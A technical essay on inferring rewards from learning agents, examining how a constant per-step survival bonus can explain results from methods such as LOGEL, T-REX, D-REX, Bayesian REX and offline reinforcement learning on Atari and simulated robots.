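When every step earns the same reward, $r_t = c$, the term for step $t$ averages to $c\,\nabla P(T > t)$, which is $c$ times the gradient of the probability that the episode is still running. If nothing can end the episode early, that probability is 1 whatever the agent does, so every term averages to zero.

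This holds only on average. In a single batch of experience the sum of log-probability gradients is rarely exactly zero, so even at a fixed horizon a constant reward adds noise to the update. An observer with the learner's exact batch and parameter change could in principle recover $c$ from that noise, but one who sees only other trajectories from the same policy could not.

### Telling distance from survival

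The robot in the earlier example always ran at the same speed and learned only to fall later, so its episodes could not determine the reward per metre, $w$, and the living bonus, $c$, separately. Whether its policy updates can separate them depends on what the policy can change.

Give the robot a policy with two parameters, $x$ for balance and $y$ for speed. Suppose that the expected length is $100x$ steps and that the robot covers $0.05y$ metres per step, so the expected distance is $5xy$ metres. At $x = 2$ and $y = 1$ the gradient of length is $(100, 0)$ and the gradient of distance is $(5, 10)$. These point in different directions. With a known learning rate of 0.001, an observer who sees the update $(\Delta x, \Delta y)$ solves

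$$0.001\,(5w + 100c) = \Delta x, \qquad 0.001\,(10w) = \Delta y$$

The solution is unique. If the update is $(0.1, 0.2)$, then $w = 20$ and $c = 0$.

Now suppose the speed is fixed at 0.05 metres per step and the two parameters, $u$ for the hip and $v$ for the ankle, affect only balance, so the expected episode length is $100uv$ steps. At $u = 2$ and $v = 1$, the gradient of length is $(100, 200)$ and the gradient of distance is $(5, 10)$, exactly 0.05 times as large. The same proportion holds at every other setting of $u$ and $v$, so further updates don't help distinguish a reward for distance from a reward for episode length.

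| Reward | Update to balance and speed | Update to hip and ankle |
|---|---|---|
| Distance only: $w = 20$, $c = 0$ | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.2) |
| Survival only: $w = 0$, $c = 1$ | (0.1, 0) | (0.1, 0.2) |
| Survival, forward movement penalised: $w = -20$, $c = 2$ | (0.1, −0.2) | (0.1, 0.2) |

All the information in the middle column is in the speed parameter, since balance improves by the same amount under all three rewards.

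Nearly parallel directions also make the estimates sensitive to small errors. Suppose the speed parameter has little effect on distance, so that the gradient of distance is $(5, 0.1)$ instead of $(5, 10)$. An error of 0.01 in the observed change to that parameter then shifts the estimate of $w$ by 100 instead of by 1, and shifts $c$ by 5 in the opposite direction to compensate. The observer wrongly infers a large reward for distance and a large living penalty, or the reverse.

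Knowing the learning rate sometimes helps when the gradients of length and distance are parallel. Take a policy with one parameter $x$ that gives an expected length of $100x$ steps and an expected distance of $5x^2$ metres. The gradients are parallel because there is only one parameter, but between $x = 1$ and $x = 2$ the gradient of distance doubles from 10 to 20, while the gradient of length stays at 100. Two updates with known learning rates, one at each point, therefore determine both $w$ and $c$. If the observer has to estimate a separate learning rate for each update, they no longer do, because a doubled step could equally result from a doubled learning rate.

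### Reward weights fitted to gradient steps

Ramponi and colleagues turn this calculation into an algorithm called LOGEL. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features, $\omega^\top \phi(s,a)$, and look for the weights that best explain the observed steps:

$$\min_\omega \sum_k \big\| (\theta_{k+1} - \theta_k) - \alpha_k \nabla\psi(\theta_k)\,\omega \big\|^2$$

Here $\psi(\theta)$ is the expected discounted sum of each feature, and each column of $\nabla\psi$ is the gradient for one feature. The problem is ordinary least squares, and it has a single solution if no combination of the columns cancels at every update. With one distance feature and one constant, this is the condition in the robot example. The paper's error bound grows as the columns come closer to cancelling.

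An outside observer rarely knows the parameters or the learning rates, so LOGEL first fits a policy to the trajectories from each stage of learning (*behavioural cloning*), then alternates between estimating the learning rates and the reward weights. Doubling all the rates and halving all the weights gives the same policy updates, so this method recovers the weights only up to a positive factor. That is still enough to determine the sign of a living bonus and its size relative to the other weights.

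The constant drops out in Ramponi and colleagues' grid world. The grid has five areas with one feature each, and exactly one feature equals 1 at any step. The five features therefore always add up to 1, and a constant reward gives them all the same weight. Every trajectory lasts 20 steps, and reaching the goal returns the agent to the start without ending the episode. The five gradients therefore sum to zero, so adding the same number to all five weights changes no expected update. Ramponi and colleagues report that LOGEL recovers the weights, so sampling noise or a penalty on large weights must have determined the constant. An error in the constant would be easy to miss, because the true weights (−3, −1, −5, 7 and 0) average only −0.4, and subtracting that average turns the weight vector by less than 6 degrees.

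Ramponi and colleagues' preliminary experiment in a traffic simulator is the only one in these papers that gives a constant its own weight in a task where behaviour plausibly affects duration. A car has to enter a road with higher priority, and the four features are a constant for each decision step, jerk, harsh slowing and crashes. After normalisation, the recovered weight on the constant was 0.0401, against a true value of 0.0017, and the weight on crashes was 0.9424, against 0.9980. Ramponi and colleagues call the recovered weights "quite similar" to the real ones, but the two sets treat episode length very differently. Since all four features look like penalties, a crash is as bad as about 590 extra decision steps under the true weights and only about 24 under the recovered ones. If a crash ends the episode, an agent trained on the recovered weights has much more reason to crash to cut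 a delay short. The learner in this experiment did not follow the policy gradient that LOGEL assumes, so the error may come from the wrong learning rule and not from any difficulty specific to constants.

Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, replace the weighted features with a neural network. They assume that the learner uses REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, with a small, known learning rate. Each step $t$ then changes the parameters by

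$$\alpha\, r_t\,\gamma^t\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The observer divides 5,000 trajectories into bundles of 15 consecutive ones and clones a policy from each bundle. It then trains the reward network so that this formula reproduces the change from each clone to the next.

Textbook REINFORCE multiplies the log-probability gradient at each step by the sum of all rewards from that step on. The update above uses only the immediate reward, so an action that prevents a fall earns no credit for the later steps it makes possible. In any state, the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero over the policy's own choices, because the probabilities always sum to 1. A living bonus, which is the same at every step, therefore has no expected effect on the policy, even when episodes vary in length. An observer who models learning this way cannot infer a living bonus at any horizon,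 except from sampling noise.

Sivakumar and colleagues' experiment would not have exposed the problem, because every trajectory lasts exactly 15 steps. The agent crosses a 7 by 7 grid, losing between 2 and 5 points on most squares and earning 20 at the goal. Policies trained on the learned reward averaged about 57.8, compared with 57.5 for the original agent. Scores that high are possible only if the goal does not end the episode. An agent that enters the goal on the twelfth move and stays there earns 20 four times and loses at least 2 eleven times, for a total of at most 58. The researchers also normalise and scale the learned reward before comparing it with the true one, which would hide an error in the constant.

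### Reading a reward from a soft improvement

The earliest of these methods needs no gradients. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, assume that the learner values reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions random, and that each new policy is a *soft policy improvement* on the last. Let $Q(s,a)$ be what the learner expects from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following its old policy $\pi_1$. The new policy is

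$$\pi_2(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\eta}}{Z(s)}$$

where $\eta$ sets the weight on randomness and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives $\eta \ln \pi_2(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - \eta \ln Z(s)$, so the new policy reveals $Q$ up to one unknown number per state. $Q$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Removing the second part leaves

$$\bar r(s,a) = \eta \ln \pi_2(a \mid s) + \eta\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1(\cdot \mid s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot \mid s'))\big]$$

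where KL measures how much the two policies differ. Jacq and colleagues prove that $\bar r$ equals the true reward up to potential shaping, so a single perfectly observed improvement is enough to find the optimal policy.

In an endless task, the policy updates don't determine a constant added to the reward at every step, but this is harmless. The derivation also extends to tasks that terminate. If the learner assigns finished episodes a value of zero, the unknown shaping term is also zero at terminal states, and shaping with this property preserves any real incentive to survive. Two consecutive policies can therefore reveal a per-step bonus for staying alive, which a ranking of equally long snippets cannot.

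The level of the recovered reward depends on how random the learner's policy was, and it is right only for a new agent that receives the same bonus for randomness. Suppose that the policy has stopped changing, that $\eta = 1$, and that in every state the learner takes one action with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The recovered rewards are $\ln 0.9 = -0.105$ and $\ln 0.1 = -2.303$, which average −0.325 per step. The randomness bonus adds exactly 0.325, so survival itself earns nothing. An agent trained without that bonus receives only negative rewards. If the unlikely action ended the episode, the agent would prefer it to 22 more steps of the likely one. With continuous actions the logarithm is of a density, which can exceed 1, so a policy with tightly clustered actions can instead produce a living bonus.

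When the observer must estimate policies from trajectories, Jacq and colleagues initialise the reward as the log-probability of the actions in the last batch, then adjust it to explain all the observed improvements. They observed PPO learners on four simulated robots and scaled the scores so that the first observed policy gets 0 and the last gets 1. The agent trained on the learned reward scored 1.54 on Reacher, 1.40 on HalfCheetah and 1.53 on Ant, but −0.99 on Hopper, far below the first observed policy.

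Hopper is a one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls or tilts too far, or after 1,000 steps, according to Gymnasium's documentation. Jacq and colleagues suspect that frequent falls early in training produced "strongly absorbing states" that the observer inferred to be rewarding, but they leave testing this to future work. A reward that makes falling attractive would explain the score. But Ant episodes can also end early, and the method worked on Ant, so variable episode length can't be the whole explanation.

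Ramponi and colleagues reproduced the Hopper failure, while LOGEL succeeded on the same task using two features, forward movement and action size. The true reward also includes a bonus for staying alive, according to the documentation for Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor. LOGEL had no constant feature to represent that bonus but still did well, presumably because the robot has to stay upright to move forward. Omitting the constant protects against a spurious survival bonus, though it would fail on a task where survival matters for its own sake.

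The LOGEL experiments also included T-REX with time-ordered rankings. It learned a useful reward on Hopper, though a weaker one than LOGEL's, and failed on Reacher, where an arm moves its tip to a target in episodes of fixed length. These results could mean that T-REX mostly learned to reward survival, or that reaching is harder to rank when the target moves between episodes. Nobody ran an agent on a reward of +1 per step to test the survival explanation.

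### The price of a known learning rule

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show how the conclusions weaken as the assumptions do. If the observer knows only that the learner's average shortfall vanishes, the proof that reward values are unrecoverable takes a few lines. A learner that always picks the same action behaves perfectly if only that action is rewarded, but also if the reward is constant across all actions, so the observer can't tell the two cases apart.

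Under their stronger assumption the learner picks actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta \hat R(a)}$, where $\hat R$ is its current estimate of the reward and $\beta$ is known. In the version without states, the observer records how often each action has occurred, $p(a)$, and predicts

$$R(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log p(a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} \log p(a')\Big) + \frac{\sigma}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

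where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. If the learner's own errors shrink fast enough, the average error of this prediction falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$, although the bound is weak when some actions are rare. The term $\sigma$ is the total reward over all actions, and the observer has to supply it. For two actions chosen 90% and 10% of the time, with $\beta = 1$, the rewards come out as 1.10 and −1.10 if $\sigma = 0$, and as 6.10 and 3.90 if $\sigma = 10$. In tasks with states, the same assumption fixes the total of the action values in each state. An observer who wanted to know what it is worth to still be running would have to assume most of the answer.

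| Work | Test tasks | Does episode length vary? | Treatment of termination | What the observer recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacq and colleagues | Grid world; four robots | Not in the grid world, Reacher or HalfCheetah; yes in Hopper and Ant | The grid resets the agent; no correction for falls | A reward that beat the learner on three of four robots |
| Ramponi and colleagues | Grid world; Reacher and Hopper; a road junction | Not in the grid world or Reacher; yes in Hopper; probably at the junction | The grid resets the agent; no correction for falls | Useful rewards on both robots; an inflated constant at the junction |
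| Sivakumar and colleagues | Grid world | No, always 15 steps | Reaching the goal does not end the episode | The shape of the reward, after normalisation |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | None, theory only | No | None within the single episode | Guarantees up to a total fixed in advance |

None of the four examines whether episode length explains what the observer learned. Most of their successes come from tasks where a living bonus could not have affected behaviour, so those successes are poor evidence about tasks where it could.

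Still, in the robot example a single update separated three rewards that no ranking of those episodes could separate. But a mistake about the learning rule can turn into a mistake about the constant. Suppose the robot with adjustable balance and speed trains on distance alone, but uses Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter. Adam's first step moves every parameter by about the same amount, say 0.1, whereas plain gradient ascent would have moved them by 0.1 and 0.2. An observer who assumes plain gradient ascent at a rate of 0.001 solves the two equations and gets $w = 10$ and $c = 0.5$. The observer fits the update perfectly but attributes half of the learner's apparent interest in staying upright to a living bonus that does not exist. If the next step is also 0.1 for both parameters, the estimates drift to about 9.5 and 0.48, a faint sign that something is wrong.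 All of the robot experiments above used PPO, which normally runs on Adam.

As a safeguard, the observer can check the inferred reward against updates not used to fit it. *Multiagent Learning from Learners*, which extends the method of Jacq and colleagues to several agents learning at once, already uses recovered rewards to predict the agents' next policy improvements. In the robot example, predicting changes in speed would distinguish a reward for distance from a reward for survival, but predicting changes in balance would not.

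Cloning adds another source of error because two networks can behave identically with different weights, so the difference between two clones may not resemble the learner's actual step. Sivakumar and colleagues use only the last layer of each clone for this reason. When they cloned the agent's 16-unit network with a 32-unit one, the average score dropped to 46.9. With their bundle size and discount factor, their error bound for cloning is informative only if consecutive policies differ by less than about 1 part in 56,000.

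Someone who trained the learner can most easily justify assuming a known update rule, but that person usually has the reward function too. The assumption is hardest to justify for human learners, whose rewards are the ones worth inferring, because nobody can write down their update rule.

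## Experiments that leave only episode length, or take it away

The algebra shows only when a living bonus can fit a ranking. Researchers have measured how much of a trained agent's success the bonus accounts for in two ways. In the first, they train an agent on a constant reward instead of the learned one and compare the scores. In the second, they learn a reward in a task where every episode has the same length, so a constant reward can't explain the ranking or guide the agent.

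### Seven Atari games at +1 per step

Brown and colleagues trained a *live-long baseline*, an agent that receives +1 for every observation, to check whether the sigmoid's positive output explained D-REX's Atari scores. The rest of the set-up is the same as for D-REX. PPO trains for 50 million frames from each of three random seeds, and the reported score is the best seed's average over 20 episodes. The demonstrator, a partly trained PPO agent, supplied ten episodes per game, and the clone is a policy trained to copy them.

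| Game | Demonstrator, average | Demonstrator, best | Clone | D-REX | +1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 1,268.6 | 7,220 | 5,583.5 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 29.75 | 94.7 | 68.85 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 83.4 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 770 | 850 | 1,013.75 | 22,543.8 | 17,073.75 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930 | 426.5 | 1,122.5 | 624 |

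In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, the agent trained with a constant reward of +1 per step beat the best demonstration, which papers on reward extrapolation usually count as success. It used no demonstrations and reached about three quarters of D-REX's score in these games.

Q\*bert is a particularly weak test. The D-REX agent exploited a known loophole that gives nearly unlimited points. The T-REX agent also scored very high, at 32,346, although Brown and colleagues found that its learned reward predicted the true returns poorly. The live-long result helps explain this, since an agent evidently needs little more than a reward for surviving to do well in this game.

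Brown and colleagues explain, however, that a player in Enduro or Seaquest can make the episode last arbitrarily long by doing nothing, so a reward of +1 per step gives the agent no reason to play. D-REX beat the best demonstration in both games, so the rewards it learned there must contain more than a constant.

Part of that advantage may come from the do-nothing recordings at the bottom of D-REX's ranking, since the constant reward fails in these two games when agents survive by idling. But the recordings can't be essential, because T-REX didn't use them and its agents still scored 587 in Enduro and 747 in Seaquest.

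The gaps in the other games are harder to interpret. In Beam Rider, the D-REX agent's episode scores had a standard deviation of 2,222, so the average of 20 episodes has a standard error of about 500, and the gap of 1,637 is about three times that. But the standard error covers only the variation between episodes of one trained agent, and Brown and colleagues report no spread for the live-long agents. Taking the best of three seeds also favours whichever reward gives more erratic training. If final scores are normally distributed across seeds, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

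In Pong, the agent trained on a constant reward beat the D-REX agent, but both did worse than the average demonstration. The result is therefore stronger evidence that D-REX failed than that rewarding survival worked.

A high score with a reward of +1 per step shows that a constant reward is enough to do well in the game, but not that the learned reward is constant. The learned reward in Breakout may track broken bricks, and the live-long agent would score 69 either way. D-REX's higher score doesn't rule out survival bias in its reward either, because a large living bonus with a small useful component could also beat a living bonus alone.

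The experiment also tests rewards inferred from an improving agent only indirectly. D-REX ranks episodes by injected noise rather than training time, and its 100 Atari episodes all come from one cloned policy that acts at random with probability 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.02. In a game where random play soon ends in death, this ranking will follow episode length. But an agent in training also changes its strategy, and its episodes may lengthen for other reasons.

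### The same constant beside T-REX

The live-long agent uses no demonstrations, so its scores are also a rough baseline for T-REX, which trained its Atari agents with the same algorithm for the same number of frames. T-REX scored higher in six of the seven games, including Breakout (221 against 69) and Space Invaders (1,033 against 624). In Beam Rider, the reward T-REX learned from true rankings did worse than a reward of +1 per step (3,336 against 5,584). T-REX's score there was still two and a half times that of the best demonstration, and Brown and colleagues counted it as a success.

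T-REX's results with human rankings may point to the same thing. Brown and colleagues paid crowdworkers to say which of two episodes was better, took the majority answer, and compared it with the true scores. In Beam Rider the majority answers were 63% accurate, yet the agent trained on them scored 3,457, slightly more than with perfect rankings. In Enduro they were 59% accurate and the agent scored 0.03.

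If the networks learned little from the labels, the sigmoid would still have made their reward positive at every step. Such a reward should work in Beam Rider and fail in Enduro, as +1 per step does. However, T-REX also trained its Enduro reward differently, on whole episodes, and even perfect labels might have helped more in one game than in the other. Training a T-REX agent on shuffled labels would settle whether the networks learned much from the labels, but nobody ran that comparison.

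### A discriminator that never learned anything

A similar result comes from adversarial imitation learning, in which a classifier called the *discriminator* learns to tell an expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent is rewarded for steps that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on Hopper, the one-legged robot, with an untrained discriminator fixed at 0.5 for every input. Their reward formula therefore gave the agent $-\ln(1 - 0.5) \approx 0.69$ at every step. The agent received no demonstrations or other information about hopping, but it scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score.

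It also outperformed behavioural cloning, which did have demonstrations. This result is less impressive because Kostrikov and colleagues kept only every twentieth step of the expert's trajectories to make imitation harder. They note that cloning is competitive with adversarial imitation when it has full trajectories.

The agent may have scored 1,000 by standing still. Hopper's official reward includes a bonus of 1 point per step for staying upright, so a robot that stood still for the full 1,000 steps would score about 1,000. If so, the agent learned only to survive, and it reached a third of the expert's score because the official reward gives so many points for survival. The score alone doesn't show whether the robot moved. A measure such as distance travelled would give a motionless robot zero.

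### Robots ranked by training time

T-REX's robot experiments do use distance, and they directly test rewards inferred from an improving agent, because Brown and colleagues repeated them with time-ordered rankings. They used only the worst trajectories, in stages of increasing quality: the worst 9, 12 and 24 for HalfCheetah, the worst 9, 12 and 18 for Hopper, and the worst 12 and 40 for Ant. The table gives the robot's final position along the track. The T-REX figures are means and standard deviations over five training runs with five episodes each.

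| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by true return | T-REX, ranked by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 ± 1.9 | 51.4 ± 4.5 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 ± 11.0 | 54.9 ± 2.3 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 ± 3.8 | 154.7 ± 57.4 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 ± 3.2 | 10.7 ± 3.8 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 ± 1.7 | 11.4 ± 0.6 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 ± 0.4 | 11.2 ± 0.6 |
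| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 ± 2.9 | 5.6 ± 5.9 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 ± 2.5 | 1.3 ± 0.3 |

The HalfCheetah results are the strongest evidence against episode length as a general explanation. The task has no rule that ends an episode early, so a constant reward does not help there. Yet the time-ordered reward produced agents that ran further than the best demonstration at all three stages, and four times as far at the first stage.

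The robots' reward also included the task's usual control penalty, which discourages large joint forces and might have helped. Brown and colleagues checked that an agent trained on this penalty alone doesn't learn to move forward. In HalfCheetah, this check also serves as a live-long baseline, because adding a constant to the reward at each step changes nothing there. It isn't one for Hopper or Ant, where adding such a bonus to the penalty could reverse the incentive to fall early.

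On Hopper, the time-ordered agents also travelled further than the best demonstration at every stage. Standing still can't produce that result, so the reward must have favoured movement or a posture that leads to it. But survival may have contributed, since a robot that hops slowly for 1,000 steps can travel further than one that hops fast and falls. Brown and colleagues write that the time-ordered agents beat both rival imitation methods everywhere except Ant's second stage. Their figures include another exception at Hopper's third stage, where adversarial imitation reached 12.6.

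Brown and colleagues also leave unclear what the Hopper demonstrations contained. They write only that each checkpoint generated a trajectory of 1,000 steps, but a normal Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, and early checkpoints presumably fell often. They may have let the simulation run on after a fall, so that bad trajectories would include many steps with the robot on the ground, or joined several short attempts together, so that bad trajectories would include many restarts. Either way, a network could recognise poor survival from the states themselves, even in snippets of equal length.

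Ant's second stage is the one clear failure. The time-ordered agent moved 1.3 units, while the best demonstration covered 54.6 and an agent trained on the true reward covered 182. The spread was small, so nearly all 25 episodes ended close to the start. A reward that mostly favoured staying upright could produce this, but so could one that made the robot fall over at once, and Brown and colleagues don't report how long the episodes lasted. Ranking by true return also did badly at this stage, so time ordering was not the only problem.

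Rewards for the pole task can also be learned when every episode has the same length. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) changed the task so that every trajectory lasted 200 steps, even if the pole swung below the track. They used preferences over 1,000 trajectories from a random controller to learn rewards for three behaviours: balancing the pole, spinning it clockwise and spinning it anticlockwise. The random controller balanced the pole for an average of 23 steps out of 200, and the trained agent for 111. Clockwise spinning rose from 71 steps to 128, and anticlockwise spinning from 72 to 190. A reward of +1 per step is enough in the standard task, but here it would give all three behaviours the same return. The preferences were for a stated behaviour, so the result doesn't show that rewards can be learned from an agent's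 progress alone.

### Recorded data and rewards with no information

Researchers can also test a constant reward in offline reinforcement learning, by overwriting the rewards in a recorded dataset and training on it again. Shin and colleagues did this with D4RL, a standard collection of such datasets. They set every reward to zero, or to the dataset's average reward, and trained agents with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which copies the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to higher returns than expected.

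They also trained agents on rewards learned as in T-REX, from comparisons between random pairs of snippets labelled by true return. In this table, a random policy scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 100. Shin and colleagues report the last column on this scale, and the other two are converted from their raw scores.

| Dataset | Zero reward | Constant average reward | Reward learned from comparisons |
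|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 10 | 106 | 82 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 91 | 108 | 98 |
| Hopper, medium | 83 | 104 | 90 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 94 | 99 | 81 |
| Hopper, expert | 74 | 108 | 69 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 80 | 80 | 96 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 93 | 95 | 99 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 95 | 97 | 102 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 89 | 72 | 111 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 103 | 106 | 104 |
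| Maze, small | 10 | 13 | 78 |
| Maze, medium | −11 | −16 | 72 |

Shin and colleagues attribute the good results without rewards to imitation. When the reward is zero, every action leads to the same return, so AWR weights all actions equally and becomes behavioural cloning, which performs well if the data are good.

A constant reward equal to the average beats a reward of zero on all five Hopper datasets. A living bonus would explain this, but imitation doesn't. The average reward on Hopper is positive, so actions followed by longer survival have higher returns and AWR copies them more. On HalfCheetah, where no episode ends early, the constant average has no consistent advantage over zero. These results are averages over only three seeds, but the pattern is consistent with the algebra.

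The constant also beats the learned reward on every Hopper dataset. The learned reward does better on four of the five HalfCheetah datasets and, by a wide margin, in the mazes, where the recorded agent wandered between random goals. On Hopper, the learned reward gives 98% of the performance of the true reward and a constant gives 108%, so someone who tested this reward learner only on Hopper could report a good result without noticing that a constant does better.

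Hopper was an easy test in these runs. With the true reward, the raw scores were between 123 and 1,152, and a robot standing still for 1,000 steps would earn about 1,000. The constant reward did as well as the true reward partly because AWR made so little use of the true reward. Shin and colleagues then tested their own method mainly on five datasets where uninformative rewards lowered the agent's performance by at least 20% on their scale. These included both mazes but none of the Hopper datasets.

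### When the algorithm supplies the survival bias

An offline agent can even learn to survive from a reward that penalises survival. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negated true rewards. On several Hopper and Walker2d datasets (Walker2d is a two-legged robot that can also fall), these agents did well and stayed upright longer than the policies that produced the data. In a few cases they beat agents trained on the true reward.

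The cause is *pessimism*. An offline agent can't try out actions, so many offline algorithms treat anything missing from the data as bad. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. A fully pessimistic algorithm values an unknown future at −1 per step for ever, a discounted total of −100. With a reward of zero, staying among recorded states is worth 0. With a reversed reward of −0.5 per step, it is worth −50, which is still better than −100. The agent therefore keeps to behaviour that continues in the data, whatever the sign of its reward. Li and colleagues prove that sufficiently pessimistic algorithms approximately maximise the given reward subject to never leaving the data.

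This produces good behaviour only if the trajectories that continue are the good ones. Li and colleagues call one form of this condition *length bias*, meaning that longer trajectories in the data come closer to the best possible return. In the medium Hopper dataset, the score is almost proportional to episode length.

The way the data record a fall also matters. For the experiments with wrong rewards on Hopper and Walker2d, Li and colleagues removed the transitions that end an episode. If they had kept them, an agent with a reversed reward could have learned that falling stops the negative rewards. Without those transitions, the data don't show what follows a fall, and pessimism makes the agent avoid falling.

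The medium-replay datasets are closest to this report's subject because they contain the experience an agent gathered while still learning. In these datasets, Li and colleagues found a weaker link between length and score, and agents trained on wrong rewards generally did worse than agents trained on the true one. They attribute this to the varied behaviour in the data, which gives an agent many ways to stay within the data, some of them poor. So data from an improving agent doesn't always have a strong length bias, and it can have a weaker one than data from a single mediocre policy.

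On HalfCheetah, where agents cannot exploit episode length, those trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the policy that produced the data. Agents trained on the expert data still reached expert level, because they could stay within those data only by acting like the expert. Agents can therefore do well with a wrong reward through imitation as well as through episode length.

Li and colleagues also tested 15 robot-arm tasks in which success makes an episode shorter. Failed attempts ran to the 500-step limit, so the wrong rewards, which were never negative, gave most of them higher totals than the successes. The two most pessimistic algorithms still usually matched or beat behavioural cloning. A success ends with a termination signal, so nothing unknown follows it, but a failure is cut off at the limit and what would have followed is not recorded. The algorithms gave that unknown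 future a low value, which they had to carry back through hundreds of rewarded steps. They therefore avoided episodes that ended without a termination signal, which in these tasks were the longer ones.

Li and colleagues recommend training every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one, and turn the results into a score for the dataset:

$$\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{reversed}}),\, 0\}}$$

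Here $\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best achievable return, and each $J$ is the true return of an agent trained on one of the wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three agents gets 80, the score is 5. If that agent gets 0, the score is 1. A high score means that good performance on the dataset is weak evidence about the reward, but it doesn't show that episode length is the reason. The expert datasets for Hopper and Walker2d both have an infinite score, although only the Hopper data show an obvious length bias.

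## Testing learned rewards with policies that survive without doing the task

Training an agent on +1 per step shows how well it can do just by surviving, but not whether a particular learned reward favours survival. A more direct test, which doesn't require training a new agent, is to write a policy that stays alive without doing anything useful and add up the learned reward it collects. The simplest is a *no-op policy*, which chooses the "do nothing" action at every step. If its predicted return is higher than that of a policy that plays well, the learned reward ranks the two wrongly.

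Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, ran this test on five Atari games. They used T-REX's demonstrations, ranked by the true game score, so wrong labels can't explain the results.

### How Bayesian REX scores a policy

T-REX fits a single reward. The method in the 2020 paper, Bayesian REX, collects many rewards that are consistent with the same ranking. A network first learns to summarise each stack of four frames as 64 numbers, $\phi(s)$. It trains on T-REX's ranking loss and on side tasks, such as predicting how many steps separate two frames of an episode. The network then stays fixed, and the reward is a weighted sum of the 64 numbers:

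$$R(s) = w^\top \phi(s), \qquad \|w\| = 1$$

To sample weights, the algorithm starts from a random $w$ and repeatedly proposes a small change. It always accepts a change that makes the ranking more probable under the Bradley–Terry model, and sometimes accepts one that makes it less probable. After 200,000 proposals, the weights it has visited approximate the range of rewards that are plausible given the ranking. This stage compares whole episodes, so a constant reward per step doesn't cancel out the way it does between snippets of equal length.

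To score a policy, Brown and colleagues play 100 episodes, add up the features in each and average the totals. Multiplying this average by each sampled $w$ gives one undiscounted predicted return per sampled reward. They report the mean and the 5th percentile of these returns. The 5th percentile is meant as a cautious estimate, since it is low if even 5% of the sampled rewards give the policy a low return.

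The side task about elapsed steps may cause trouble. Brown and colleagues include it so that the features capture long-term progress, but it also trains the network to recognise how late in an episode a frame comes. They observe that many of the Breakout features track how much time has passed.

### An idle ship that lasts 100,000 steps

Brown and colleagues scored four checkpoints, A to D, of an agent trained on the true score. They noticed that longer episodes tended to have higher scores, and suspected that a small positive reward at every step could add up to a high total for a long, useless episode. In Beam Rider, a ship that takes no actions survives until the emulator times out. The last column of this table is the predicted mean divided by the episode length.

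| Beam Rider policy | Game score | Length | Predicted mean | 5th percentile | Mean per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480.6 | 1,372.6 | 17.1 | 7.9 | 0.0125 |
| B | 703.4 | 1,412.8 | 22.7 | 11.9 | 0.0161 |
| C | 1,828.5 | 2,389.9 | 45.5 | 24.9 | 0.0190 |
| D | 2,586.7 | 2,965.0 | 57.6 | 31.5 | 0.0194 |
| No-op | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0.0010 |

The no-op policy scores zero in the game, but its mean predicted return is almost twice checkpoint D's. The learned reward does distinguish playing from idling, since D receives about 0.019 per step and the no-op policy only 0.001. However, no-op episodes last about 34 times as long as D's. At the same reward per step, a no-op episode as long as D's would have a predicted return of about 3, well below checkpoint A's.

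The 5th percentile is a clear warning here. At least one in twenty sampled rewards penalizes the idle ship by 0.016 or more per step, which adds up to a very large loss over 100,000 steps. The ranking contained no idle episodes, so it did not determine the value of an idle screen, and the sampled rewards assign it different values.

An agent trained on a reward that fails this test may still learn to play. The predicted returns are undiscounted, but reinforcement learning usually discounts future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady 0.019 per step from playing adds up to at most 1.9, however long the episode lasts, and a steady 0.001 from idling adds up to at most 0.1, so playing is far better. Brown and colleagues trained agents on rewards from this procedure, and those agents did play Beam Rider, averaging more than 5,500 points.

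Even so, much of that score came from survival. In a separate set of evaluation games, these agents earned between 0.48 and 0.60 points per step, compared with 0.90 for checkpoint D, but their episodes lasted more than three times as long. Their average scores are also close to the live-long baseline's 5,584 points.

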